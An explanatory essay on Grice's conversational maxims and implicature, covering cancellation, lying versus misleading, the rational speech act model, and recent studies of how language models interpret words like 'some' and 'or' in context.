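# How context changes what conversational maxims require

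## Grice's maxims and what they leave open

Conversational maxims are general rules that people follow, and expect others to follow, when they talk for a shared purpose. The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) presented them in lectures at Harvard in 1967 and published the relevant lecture as *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In brief, they require speakers to give enough information, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. Grice used these rules to explain how people often convey more than their words mean. His account became a standard starting point for pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean by their words in particular circumstances.

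The maxims sound like common sense, partly because each leaves something unspecified. Grice gave no general account of how much information is enough or what it should be relevant to. Probably no one could, since a job reference and a chat between neighbours call for such different things.

### What a speaker says and what a speaker implicates

Grice came to the study of conversation through logic. Logicians give words such as "or", "if" and "some" exact definitions, and many philosophers thought that the everyday words differ in meaning from these logical counterparts. Grice thought this was broadly a mistake, caused by paying too little attention to the conditions that govern conversation. A word doesn't necessarily mean everything that people regularly use it to convey.

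Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker conveys without saying it, which he called an implicature. Suppose A asks B how their friend C is getting on in his job at a bank, and B replies that C likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B has plainly suggested something more, perhaps that C is the sort of man who might yield to the temptations of the job.

What is said, in Grice's sense, stays close to the conventional meaning of the words but still depends partly on context. Anyone who knows English knows roughly what "He is in the grip of a vice" means, but to know what the speaker said, a hearer also needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker was talking, and whether "vice" means a bad habit or a clamp. So a hearer relies on context before any maxim applies.

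Some implicatures, which Grice called conventional, come from the meanings of particular words. A speaker who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" is committed by the meaning of "therefore" to the man's bravery following from his being English, although Grice did not count this as part of what is said. Grice introduced the maxims to explain conversational implicatures, which a hearer works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating.

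### The cooperative principle and its maxims

Grice observed that people in conversation do not normally produce a string of disconnected remarks. They recognise some common purpose, or at least a direction that they all accept. They may fix it at the start, for instance by proposing a question for discussion, or it may emerge as they talk. In casual conversation, it may be so vague that it leaves them a lot of latitude, but at every stage some remarks would still be out of place. Grice therefore proposed a general rule, the cooperative principle, which says that a speaker's contribution should be what "the accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange" requires at that point in the conversation.

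The maxims spell this out under four headings, with names that echo Kant. The middle column below gives Grice's wording, and the right column lists questions it leaves open.

| Head | Maxim | What context has to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Make your contribution as informative as is required" for the current purposes of the exchange | Informative enough for which purpose? |
| Quantity | "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required" | Too much for whom, and at what stage? |
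| Quality (general rule) | "Try to make your contribution one that is true" | True to what degree of precision? |
| Quality | "Do not say what you believe to be false" | False taken literally, or as the hearer will take it? |
| Quality | "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence" | Adequate by what standard? |
| Relation | "Be relevant" | Relevant to what? |
| Manner (general rule) | "Be perspicuous", that is, clear | Clear to whom? |
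| Manner | "Avoid obscurity of expression" | Obscure to which hearers? |
| Manner | "Avoid ambiguity" | Ambiguous to a hearer who knows what? |
| Manner | "Be brief (avoid unnecessary prolixity)" | Brief compared with what other wording? |
| Manner | "Be orderly" | In order of time, of importance, or of something else? |

Grice compared Quantity to helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws at a particular stage, a good helper hands over four, not two or six. How much information a speaker should give also depends on what it is needed for, though it can't be counted like screws. In another of his examples, A is planning a trip through France with B and wants to visit a friend if the detour is not too long. A asks where the friend lives, and B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." That might be enough in small talk, but it is too little for planning a route. A will conclude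 that B doesn't know the town, because naming one would then mean guessing, which would break a maxim of Quality.

Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much. Extra information might merely waste time, but it might also raise side issues or lead hearers to look for a point that isn't there. He also suspected that the maxim of relevance would already exclude such information. If so, deciding how much is too much means deciding what is relevant, which is no easier.

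Quality leaves context to settle how precise a speaker must be, even though it seems more basic than the other maxims. Grice wondered whether the maxim against saying what one believes false belonged on the list at all, since the other maxims seem to apply only once hearers assume that the speaker is observing it. People also judge a liar more harshly than a bore. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Mike is asked when dinner will be served and says "At six o'clock". Ordinarily he means close enough to six for the purpose in hand, and nobody would complain if the food arrived at 6:01. If he were reporting when a swimmer touched the wall in an Olympic final, a minute's error might well be too much. On the entry's analysis, what Mike says about dinner is strictly false if the food comes at 6:01, but what he means allows some leeway. Whether the leeway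 belongs to what he says or to what he means, a hearer needs to know the acceptable margin.

The standard for "adequate evidence" varies even more. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022), a paper on norms for conversational AI systems, compares the ways scientists communicate. In a peer-reviewed article, most claims need support from other published work. When the same scientists brainstorm hypotheses in informal conversation, they may properly share untested hunches, which can be useful there even if they would be reckless in print.

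Relation is the shortest entry in the table and the one that troubled Grice most. He admitted that "Be relevant" conceals questions about what kinds of relevance exist, how the focus of relevance shifts during an exchange, and how to allow for legitimate changes of subject. He found these questions "exceedingly difficult" and hoped to return to them. In his analogy, someone mixing ingredients for a cake does not want a partner to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the oven cloth may be useful twenty minutes later.

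Manner concerns how a speaker says something. In one of Grice's examples, A talks to B in front of a child and is deliberately obscure, hoping that B will understand and the child will not. The same words have to be clear to B and obscure to the child, so whether they are obscure depends on the hearer. In another example, a reviewer writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of "Home sweet home", rather than that she sang it. This is long-winded only because the word "sang" was available and nearly adequate. Readers who notice the shorter wording ask why the reviewer avoided it, and conclude that the performance was dreadful.

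Grice acknowledged two further weaknesses in his account. He had stated the maxims as though people talked only to exchange information as effectively as possible, which he called too narrow because people also talk to influence what others do. He was also unsure why hearers are entitled to expect cooperation. People do cooperate, out of habits they learned as children, but he wanted to show that doing so is reasonable. For a time he thought of conversation as something like a contract between people doing a job together, but he gave this up as the whole explanation because it fits quarrels and letters badly. He then tried arguing that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information, or about influencing and being influenced, has an interest in exchanges that roughly follow the maxims. He did not know whether this argument succeeds, and he thought he could not find out until he was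 much clearer about relevance.

### Working out an implicature

Grice's most familiar example helps show what the maxims contribute and what comes from elsewhere. A is standing by a car that obviously won't move and tells B, "I am out of petrol." B replies, "There is a garage round the corner" ("garage" here means a place that sells petrol). B has said only that the garage exists, but implicates that it is, or at least may be, open and has petrol to sell.

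According to Grice, a hearer who works out an implicature draws on the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to; on the cooperative principle and the maxims; on the context of the remark; on other background knowledge; and on the fact, or the assumption, that both parties have all this available and know that they do. His comment on the petrol example is brief, but he also gave a general pattern for such reasoning, and with its help one can fill in the steps:

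1. B has said that there is a garage round the corner. A knows this from the words, and from knowing where the two of them are standing.
2. A has no reason to think that B is not cooperating. B came over, heard what the trouble was and replied to it.
3. Given the stranded car and A's remark, the purpose of the exchange is to get A some petrol. A knows that garages sell petrol, and also that they close and sometimes run out. A garage that B believed to be shut would be no use, and mentioning it would be irrelevant.
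4. So B can be observing "Be relevant" only if B thinks that the garage is open and has petrol, or thinks this possible.
5. B knows that A can see all this, and has done nothing to stop A from drawing the conclusion.
6. B therefore intends A to draw it, or is at least willing to let A do so, and has implicated it.

People don't usually reason this way consciously. Grice allowed that a hearer may grasp an implicature by intuition, but he counted it as conversational only if an argument of this kind could replace the intuition. The argument depends largely on the circumstances. If A had been looking for somewhere to get a puncture mended, B's sentence would have had the same meaning but no implicature about petrol.

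In Grice's garage example, B need only think it possible that the garage is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry has a version in which A may infer that B believes he has good evidence that it is open. The entry attributes this inference to Manner and Quality together, whereas Grice appealed to relevance. The difference between the two conclusions could matter to a driver deciding whether to walk to the garage, but the maxims do not determine which is right. Presumably that depends on things like whether it is noon or midnight and whether B seems to be local.

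Critics object to this looseness. Under Grice's definition, a speaker implicates something only if he could not be cooperating without believing it. But there are normally several ways to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature gives the example of a lorry driver in a blizzard who tells his dispatcher, ironically, that the weather is lovely. If the dispatcher has no other report of the weather, the remark would be just as cooperative if it were sincere. *Reasoning About Implicature* (1987), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Pittsburgh, includes a chapter arguing that Grice's theory does not yield detailed and testable predictions. Grice had conceded part of the point, noting that several suppositions may each preserve the assumption of cooperation, that the list of them may be open-ended, and that the implicature is then correspondingly indeterminate.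 In the petrol example, the implicature is easy to work out because the breakdown rules out nearly everything else B could have had in mind.

### Cancelling an implicature

A speaker can take back an implicature without self-contradiction. If B says there is a garage and adds "but I don't know whether it is open", as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Grice, A can no longer take B to be suggesting that it is open, yet nothing B said has become false. B could not add that there is no garage without self-contradiction. Philosophers call taking back an implicature "cancellation", and use it to test whether part of what a speaker conveys belongs to the meaning of the words.

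The petrol example illustrates cancellation slightly awkwardly. On Grice's cautious reading, B implicates only that the garage may be open, so the extra clause cancels nothing, because B still treats that as possible. To cancel this weaker suggestion, B would have to add that the garage is shut, and A would then wonder why B had mentioned it.

Grice made his claim about cancellation for one class of implicature, generalized implicatures, which a form of words normally carries unless something special intervenes. "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that the woman is not X's wife, mother or sister. The suggestion about the garage is particularized, meaning it arises from the special features of one occasion. Later writers apply the cancellation test to both kinds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's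 party and she replies "I have to work", which implicates that she is not. She would not have implicated this if she had added "But I might be able to leave early."

The setting can also cancel an implicature without any added words, by making it clear that the speaker does not intend the usual suggestion. The evidence that an implicature is absent may therefore lie entirely outside the sentence.

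### Ways of failing a maxim

Speakers do not always observe the maxims, and what a hearer should conclude depends on how they fail. A speaker may violate a maxim quietly, which is liable to mislead hearers. If Barb did have to work but knew she was going to the party, her answer was misleading, though not a lie. A speaker may instead opt out by making it plain that he will not cooperate in the way the maxim requires, as in Grice's example, "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." *Grice's maxims*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page, lists everyday English stock phrases for opting out, including "This may just be a rumor, but..." for Quality and "I know this is off topic, but..." for Relation.

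A speaker flouts a maxim by breaking it so openly that the hearer looks for an implied meaning. In Grice's example, a philosophy teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader reasons that the teacher is not opting out, since he didn't have to write at all. The teacher can't be short of information either, because the man is his pupil, and he must know that the reader wants more than this. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but would rather not put that in writing.

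The omission alone doesn't show which kind of failure this is. If the same letter came from a language tutor who had never seen the pupil's philosophical work, it would be a fair report of what the tutor knew, and the reader would be wrong to find an insult in it. Readers recognise the flouting because they know who wrote the letter, what he was in a position to know, and what such letters usually contain.

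### Machines that converse

Grice had human speakers in mind, but developers now face the questions he left open when they design conversational agents, AI systems that exchange messages with people in ordinary language. Most such agents run on a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is and builds a reply from those probabilities. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, such as encyclopedia articles and online code repositories. They then usually apply preference training, in which people or automated systems rate alternative replies and the developers adjust the model towards the kind the raters prefer. A company that puts the agent into a product can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The prompt might describe the agent's role or likely users. Some agents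 run on a reasoning model, a language model that generates intermediate reasoning as text before the answer.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that a successful conversational agent will have to observe Grice's maxims, but that the maxims alone are not enough to guide one. They write that what each maxim requires in a given exchange depends not only on the literal meaning of what is said but also on "the implied meanings of terms, speaker expectations, and assumptions about background knowledge". They list these factors in a single sentence, then discuss particular domains, such as science and democratic debate. The list omits the purpose of the exchange, which is part of the cooperative principle. How do these factors, together with that purpose, determine what counts as enough information, adequate evidence, a relevant remark or a clear one?

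## The implied meanings of words

Suppose a teacher tells the head of her school that some of her students passed an exam. Strictly, "some" means at least one and possibly all, so her statement is true even if every student passed. The head will still conclude that some of them failed. If some did fail, she has been informative enough, because he learns of the failures without her mentioning them. If every student passed, the same true statement leaves him with a false belief, so she has not been informative enough.

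This is presumably why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the implied meanings of terms first among the things that determine what a maxim requires. But the phrase covers several things, and they don't all affect the maxims in the same way.

### Suggestions that a word usually carries

The head infers "not all" because the teacher would have used the stronger word, "all", if it were true. Linguists call this a scalar implicature. "Or" works in much the same way. When a waiter offers soup or salad, diners usually assume they can have only one, although "or" in logic allows both.

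These are generalized implicatures, which the words normally carry. By contrast, Barb's "I have to work" depended on Alan's question about Paul's party to convey that she wasn't going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature points out that if Alan had asked what she was doing today, she could have used the same sentence to convey that she was going to work.

A speaker who says "some" without wanting to suggest "not all" has to prevent this, for instance by adding "indeed, all of them". Someone who doesn't know that "some" carries this suggestion doesn't quite know how to use the word. On the entry's account, a man who had learned only its strict meaning might well mislead people without realising it. He would make a different mistake if he thought that "some athletes smoke" suggests that it is false that several do. Competent speakers know that "some" contrasts with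 "all" but not, in this way, with "several".

Even what "some" implies depends a good deal on the setting. The linguist Stephen Levinson treats generalized implicatures as defaults, which hearers draw automatically unless there is evidence against them. The encyclopedia entry gives a counterexample. Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she replies that some do. She conveys that she doesn't know about the rest, and the exchange is normal. The entry compares this to the word "bank", which can mean a row, as in "a bank of switches". That meaning is established, but it isn't the default. If this is right, "some" has a few customary implications, and hearers choose between them partly by judging what the speaker knows.

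### Unstated limits and thresholds

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of an implied meaning, a person tells a conversational agent that they feel bad about the political situation in the Middle East and asks what to do. The agent suggests doing "whatever makes you feel better". Taken literally, "whatever" includes bullying colleagues and trolling people online, if the person enjoys it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel presume that the advice covers only reasonable activities, such as talking with a friend, but they point out that nobody could get this limit from the literal meaning of the words. The example involves no contrast between a weaker and a stronger word.

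Speakers often leave out limits that hearers can infer from context. "Everyone has signed the card" means everyone in the office, and "there's nothing to eat" may mean only that the house has no food anyone wants. In these cases the hearer narrows what the speaker seems to claim, rather than adding a further claim, as when "some" is taken to imply "not all". Whether the speaker has kept to the maxim of Quality can depend on the limit, since without it "Everyone has signed the card" is obviously false.

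Advice isn't true or false in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it is good if it serves an end the listener has reason to pursue. With the limit in place, the agent's advice probably passes, though someone who wanted to know what to do might find it too vague to satisfy Quantity. Without the limit, the agent has recommended bullying to anyone who is cheered up by bullying.

Words such as "tall" depend on context for a threshold. A seven-year-old who stands 1.35 metres high is tall, but a professional basketball player of 1.90 metres is not tall by the standards of the game. The word means something like "above the height that matters here", so "Sam is tall" can't be right or wrong until the hearer knows who Sam is being compared with. Even then the threshold is blurred, since no exact height makes a seven-year-old tall.

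A threshold of this kind helps determine what the speaker says, so Quality applies to it directly. If the comparison shifts from Sam's classmates to basketball players, "Sam is tall" goes from true to false. An implicature is different, because if the teacher adds that all her students passed, she withdraws a suggestion but what she first said remains true. Philosophers disagree about whether the limit on "everyone" is part of what the speaker says or only implied. If it is part of what the speaker says, the colleague who reports that everyone has signed the card has said something true. If it is only implied, the colleague has said something false and conveyed something true, which a strict reader of Quality would have to call a violation. Nobody in the office would agree, which is some reason to think that the limit belongs to what the speaker says or that Quality applies to more than what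 speakers say.

### True words and false suggestions

In the opposite case, a teacher who knows that all her students passed says that some did. Her statement is true, but it falsely implies that not all of them passed, which raises the question of whether she has broken the maxim of Quality.

Grice's specific maxim forbids her to *say* what she believes to be false, and he used "say" narrowly, so she has kept to it. A speaker could deceive people this way without breaking either of the specific maxims of Quality. His general rule is that her *contribution* should be true, which could mean everything she conveys or only what she says. She has broken the rule on the first reading but not on the second. She has certainly broken Quantity, because the head needed to know how many passed and she held back the word that would have told him. So on Grice's account she is at fault, but possibly only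 for withholding information.

Many philosophers would say that the teacher has misled the head without lying to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes this view, even for cases where the falsehood is in the wording. In its example, someone who knows that the composer Ravel was French says "Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music". According to the entry, this is misleading but not a lie, since the speaker implies that Ravel was a Spaniard without saying so. That is hard to accept, because the hearer doesn't have to infer the falsehood, and most people who discovered the deception would probably call it a lie.

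The linguist Jörg Meibauer argued in 2005 that falsely implicating something can be a way of lying. The case is strongest for generalized implicatures. The teacher chooses "some" because she knows what it will convey, and the head ends up believing what he would have believed if she had said "not all of them passed". It seems odd that she should escape the charge of lying because she relied on what the word regularly implies rather than on its literal meaning.

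Those who distinguish lying from misleading can reply that the hearer draws the final inference himself. He could have asked "Did they all pass?", and the teacher would then have had to either tell the truth or lie. Implicatures are also often indeterminate, which makes it unclear what the lie would be. Barb might have meant that she wasn't going to the party, that she probably wasn't, or that she would rather not discuss it. In a 2012 book, the philosopher Jennifer Saul accepts that lying and misleading differ but denies that misleading is, in general, morally better. Her position seems sensible because it keeps the meaning of "lie" fairly precise without excusing the teacher.

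In American federal courts, witnesses can sometimes avoid perjury by implying a falsehood instead of saying it, contrary to the encyclopedia entry. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. His answer was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have pressed him for a direct answer. That may be a fair rule for trained questioners facing a hostile witness, but a head who asks staff about exam results doesn't expect to have to cross-examine them.

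Misleading people with true words may be the most common way to deceive. In the late 1980s the communication researcher Steven McCornack put participants in situations that had tempted other people to lie, and asked what they would say. Most of their answers mixed true and false elements, and he could not sort them into truths and lies. He later argued that people deceive most often by leaving things out. But when he and Timothy Levine tested how people judge such messages, participants found false information more deceptive than other kinds of manipulation, so people do seem to give Quality a special place. The teacher, Barb and Bronston would all pass a test that only checked whether each sentence was true. Some developers have written rules for their agents against misleading people with true statements.

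### Deriving "not all" from "some"

The rational speech act model, a probabilistic version of Grice's reasoning, calculates how strongly a hearer should believe "not all" after hearing "some". Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published an early form of it in 2012. In the model, a listener reasons about a speaker who chooses words to inform a simpler listener, one who takes them literally.

Suppose three students sat an exam. Before anyone speaks, the listener thinks it equally likely that none, one, two or three of them passed. The speaker knows how many passed and can choose between three words, "none", "some" and "all". In the formulas below, *s* is the number who passed, *u* is the word, P(*s*) is the listener's initial belief, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

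1. The literal listener rules out every result that would make the word false and keeps the rest in their original proportions: L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) if *u* is true of *s*, and 0 otherwise. "Some" is true if one, two or three passed, so each of these gets a probability of 1/3. "All" is true only if three passed, so that result gets a probability of 1.
2. The speaker picks words in proportion to the literal listener's belief in the true result: S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ L₀(*s* | *u*). If one or two students passed, "some" is the only true word and the speaker is certain to use it. If all three passed, "some" scores 1/3 and "all" scores 1, so the speaker says "some" with a probability of 1/4 and "all" with a probability of 3/4.
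3. The pragmatic listener works backwards from the word to the result: L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S₁(*u* | *s*). After "some", the results one, two and three have weights of 1, 1 and 1/4. These add up to 9/4, and dividing by that total gives 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

| Students who passed | Literal listener, after "some" | Speaker's probability of saying "some" | Pragmatic listener, after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
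| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

The probability that everyone passed has fallen from 1/3 to 1/9. In the second step, the speaker follows Grice's maxim of Quality by never using a false word, and his maxim of Quantity by favouring the word that best picks out the true result.

The listener has not ruled out that everyone passed, and how close he comes depends on how keen he thinks the speaker is to be informative. Modellers represent this keenness by a number, usually written α, and raise the literal listener's probabilities to that power before the speaker compares them. In the calculation above, α is 1. If α is 2, the probability that everyone passed falls to 1/21. If α is 0, the speaker chooses at random among the true words, and the probability is 1/5, which is still lower than the literal listener's. Part of the inference therefore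 does not depend on the speaker wanting to be informative, because a speaker who could truthfully have said "all" would not always have said "some".

The result also depends on which words the modeller puts on the list. Without "all", hearing "some" leaves the probability at 1/3. If the speaker can also say "two", meaning exactly two, they would usually say "two" if two students had passed and "all" if three had. A listener who hears "some" should then conclude, with a probability of 2/3, that exactly one did, but nobody understands the word like that. Modellers can penalise long-winded alternatives, much as Grice's maxim of brevity would, but "two" is no longer than "some". They have to build in what competent speakers already know, that "some" contrasts with "all" in a way it does not contrast with "two". The model shows how the implicature follows from the choice of words but doesn't explain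 why the choice is between those words.

### How the inference varies between words

This mechanism is too simple, because it predicts that every pair of a weaker and a stronger word will behave the same way. The calculation gives 1/9 for "good" and "excellent", just as it does for "some" and "all", but people don't treat all pairs alike. Bob van Tiel and colleagues tested 43 pairs in *Scalar Diversity* (2016). They told participants, for instance, that John had called a woman intelligent, and asked whether they would conclude that John thought she was not brilliant. The share of participants who drew the inference ranged from 4% to 100% depending on the pair, and was close to the top for "some" and "all". Participants drew it more often when the two words were further apart in meaning, and when the stronger word marked the end of a scale, as "all" does and "brilliant" does not.

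How much a speaker has to say depends partly on what hearers will infer from her choice of words. A teacher who reports that some students passed, when all did, will mislead nearly everyone. A critic who calls an excellent film good will mislead fewer people, and may just seem grudging. Both chose the weaker of two true words, but the teacher falls further short of the maxim of Quantity because her hearers rely more on her to use the stronger word if she can.

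Do language models reproduce this variation? For *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) used a language model to generate 6,000 sentences, 100 for each of 60 pairs of words. She tested whether models preferred, for example, "The movie is not excellent" to "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". She first compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two sentences, then asked the model which one it could conclude. The two methods agreed poorly, with correlations of roughly 0.10 to 0.25. Qwen2 models scored very low on the first method, but in several cases scored close to perfectly on the second when they had both sentences to choose from.

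People often don't infer "not hot" from "warm", so a model that always does fails to reflect this variation, and its near-perfect score isn't clearly a success. In only some combinations of model and test did the inference become gradually less frequent from strong word pairs to weak ones. Cho tested small, older models, so her scores are limited evidence about current agents, but her finding that the method of asking can change the answer also applies to most of the work on newer ones.

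### What happens when a model reasons for longer

In 2023 the usual question was whether language models could understand implicatures at all. Laura Ruis and colleagues asked models, for instance, whether "I wore gloves" means yes or no as a reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got about 82% of such items right, compared with an average of 86% for people. It matched people when the prompt included worked examples of the reasoning. The same year, Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared people and models on several kinds of non-literal language. Reasoning models have since raised a different question, whether reasoning for longer brings a model closer to what a speaker means.

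*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying only how much reasoning each model generated before it answered. A typical item quoted a speaker as saying "Some boys play" and asked whether the model would conclude that the speaker believed "Not all boys play". "Yes" is the implied reading and "no" the literal one.

In 30 of 40 open models (models published for anyone to run), reasoning produced a significant shift towards the literal reading of "some", "or" or both. In Qwen3-32B, the share of implied readings of "some" fell by 51 percentage points. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 also became more literal when it went from minimal to high reasoning effort, by about 21 points for "some" and 19 for "or". Results were inconsistent for modals such as "may", the third kind of logical word that Kou and colleagues tested. The researchers had also planned in advance to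 average over all the scalar implicatures in the collection these items came from. By that measure, the medium-sized model Qwen3-14B hardly changed, although its readings of "some" and "or" both became more literal.

The same extra reasoning generally helped with meanings that depend on a particular context. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers to questions and by 10.7 points on figurative language. None of the 14 models that Kou and colleagues tested on those indirect answers became significantly worse. Extra reasoning may therefore make a model better at inferring that "I've been so bored at work" means "yes, I want a new job", but worse at inferring that "some" means "not all".

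To find out where the reading changed, Kou and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-8B gave the implied reading of "some" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after the first 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and 1% after its full reasoning. Its reasoning tended to reach "not all" early and then reject it, typically by checking what the sentence strictly entails. For Qwen3-32B, the rate only fell. Some evidence suggests that people move in the opposite direction, from the literal reading to the implied one. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals", presumably because all elephants are, take longer to answer than those who accept it, and they reject it less often under time pressure, though psychologists dispute what this means.

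Longer reasoning does not have to have this effect. When Kou and colleagues started Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, the model gave the implied reading of "some" 45% of the time, compared with 12% when the reasoning started with a neutral sentence of the same length and 1% when the model reasoned in its usual way. Training matters too. In the model Tülu-3, preference training cut the implied reading from 46% to 14% before any reasoning took place. Another model gave the implied reading about twice as often after training on reasoning text. How literally a model interprets words seems to depend on what its developer has trained it to do with its reasoning, and perhaps on what the prompt encourages it to attend to.

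Four of the open models moved towards the implied reading instead. Two, Magistral-Small and an early version of openPangu, had mostly become more likely to say "yes". When Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that "no" was the implied answer, Magistral's share of implied readings fell by 53 points. The other two, Granite-3.3 and a small Nemotron model, passed that check but moved towards the literal reading when asked whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false, given the first. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reversed between the two formats. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 also moved towards the implied reading of "some", by 9 and 17 points, but Kou and colleagues tested them only with the yes/no question.

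| Model | "Some", yes/no question | "Or", yes/no question | "Some", three-way choice | "Or", three-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | +10.3 | +23.2 | −22.8 | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |

The figures, from Kou and colleagues, show the change in the share of implied readings, in percentage points, between the least and the most reasoning. The three-way choice removes any bias towards "yes", but it also changes the question to whether one sentence *must* be true if another is. That is a question about logic, and the literal answer to it is correct. The yes/no question is closer to what a hearer does in conversation, and the exceptions there are harder to dismiss.

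The literal reading is not always a mistake, either. As Kou and colleagues accept, "Some boys play" can be read either way when it has no speaker, occasion or preceding question. Choosing the literal reading matters more when someone is relying on the usual one. A programmer who tells an agent that some of the tests failed normally means that others passed, and an agent that thinks they might all have failed may look for the fault in the wrong place.

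### Taking a suggestion back

A hearer who understands an implicature should also notice when the speaker withdraws it. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested language models on both abilities with 271 items. In one item, a person offers to help and is told that someone was looking for a hand with a task, which suggests that the person could help with it. The speaker then adds that whoever wanted help must have finished by now. A model passed if it rated the suggestion more likely true than false at first, and less likely than before once the speaker had added this.

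The best model passed 76% of short, invented exchanges of this sort, and people passed 90%. On exchanges from recorded telephone conversations, the figures were 40% and 72%. The human figures are based on the averaged ratings of about five people per item, which smooths out individual mistakes and makes people look somewhat better than they are individually. Even so, the gap on real conversation is wide. Models did well when the added remark was irrelevant and they only had to keep their original view. GPT-5.4 did so in 96% of the telephone items but passed only 32% when the remark cancelled the suggestion.

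The best models matched people's perfect score on the items with "some". But when Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the sentence containing "some" and asked about the conclusion alone, two of the models still got every item right. A conclusion such as "Not all places nail them for tax" is plausible on its own, so a model can score perfectly on these items without drawing any inference from "some".

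Kou and colleagues reran these items on Qwen3-8B. With reasoning, its recognition of the implicature of "some" fell from 100% to 65%, while its recognition of cancellations rose from 46% to 94%. Both changes would follow if reasoning made the model less likely to infer "not all" from "some", or more likely to drop that inference. Neither result alone therefore shows whether reasoning makes the model better or worse at conversation.

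### The same question in different settings

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept the words constant and varied the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing a computer game. When a panicked student says it to her classmates, she is in effect admitting that she hasn't done hers. For each situation, a model had to choose among five interpretations, and the wrong ones were reasonable readings of the same question in other situations. Because the wording never changes, a model can't succeed by learning what a phrase usually conveys.

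On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88% and the best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%. (The paper's introduction gives 76% for an older model, GPT-4o, but the results table gives 62%.) Arai and Ren chose these items partly because models and people tended to disagree about them, so the gap is larger than it would be on ordinary conversation. Across all the items that people had checked, GPT-4o scored 82%.

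The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a request to turn it down, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. Arai and Ren found that models often chose interpretations that the situation allowed but did not really support, and were more likely than people to infer bad intentions.

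In these cases, models inferred too much from the words, whereas with "some" and "or" the models that reasoned for longer inferred too little. Telling an agent to read less literally might therefore correct its understanding of "some of the tests failed" but also make it more likely to interpret an offer to carry the shopping as an insult.

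## The purpose of the exchange

Someone who shouts for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. *Constructing the context through goals and schemata* quotes this example from an earlier paper by Grice to show that hearers choose between possible meanings by asking which one would fit the speaker's obvious purpose.

Purpose can also change what people infer from "some", even though the word usually suggests "not all". In an experiment in *Context in Generalized Conversational Implicatures*, 77 participants judged sentences that used "some" where "all" was true. They rejected these sentences more often when the preceding question made it matter whether "all" was true than when "some" was enough to answer it. If the head in the earlier example only wants to know whether anyone passed the exam, "some did" answers his question, and he has less reason to conclude that others failed.

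Under Grice's cooperative principle, speakers should contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the exchange requires, but he gave no method for working out what a given purpose requires. Linguists have since tried to supply one, starting either from the question people are trying to answer or from the decision they are trying to make.

### Relevance to a question

Suppose some friends are deciding where to have dinner. If one of them says that her knee hurts, the others will take her to be asking for somewhere close by. If she says that Route 20 is the longest road in the United States, they won't see the point. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, use these examples to explain the question under discussion, which is the question people are trying to answer at that point in a conversation. Here it is "Where should we eat?",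 and it guides the conversation even if nobody has asked it aloud.

*Information structure in discourse* (Roberts 2012, in circulation since 1996) gives the standard formal account. Roberts treats conversation as a cooperative game in which the players try to find out how things are. They start from their common ground, the information that they take for granted and assume the others take for granted too. The common ground leaves many possibilities open, and a question sorts these into groups, one for each complete answer.

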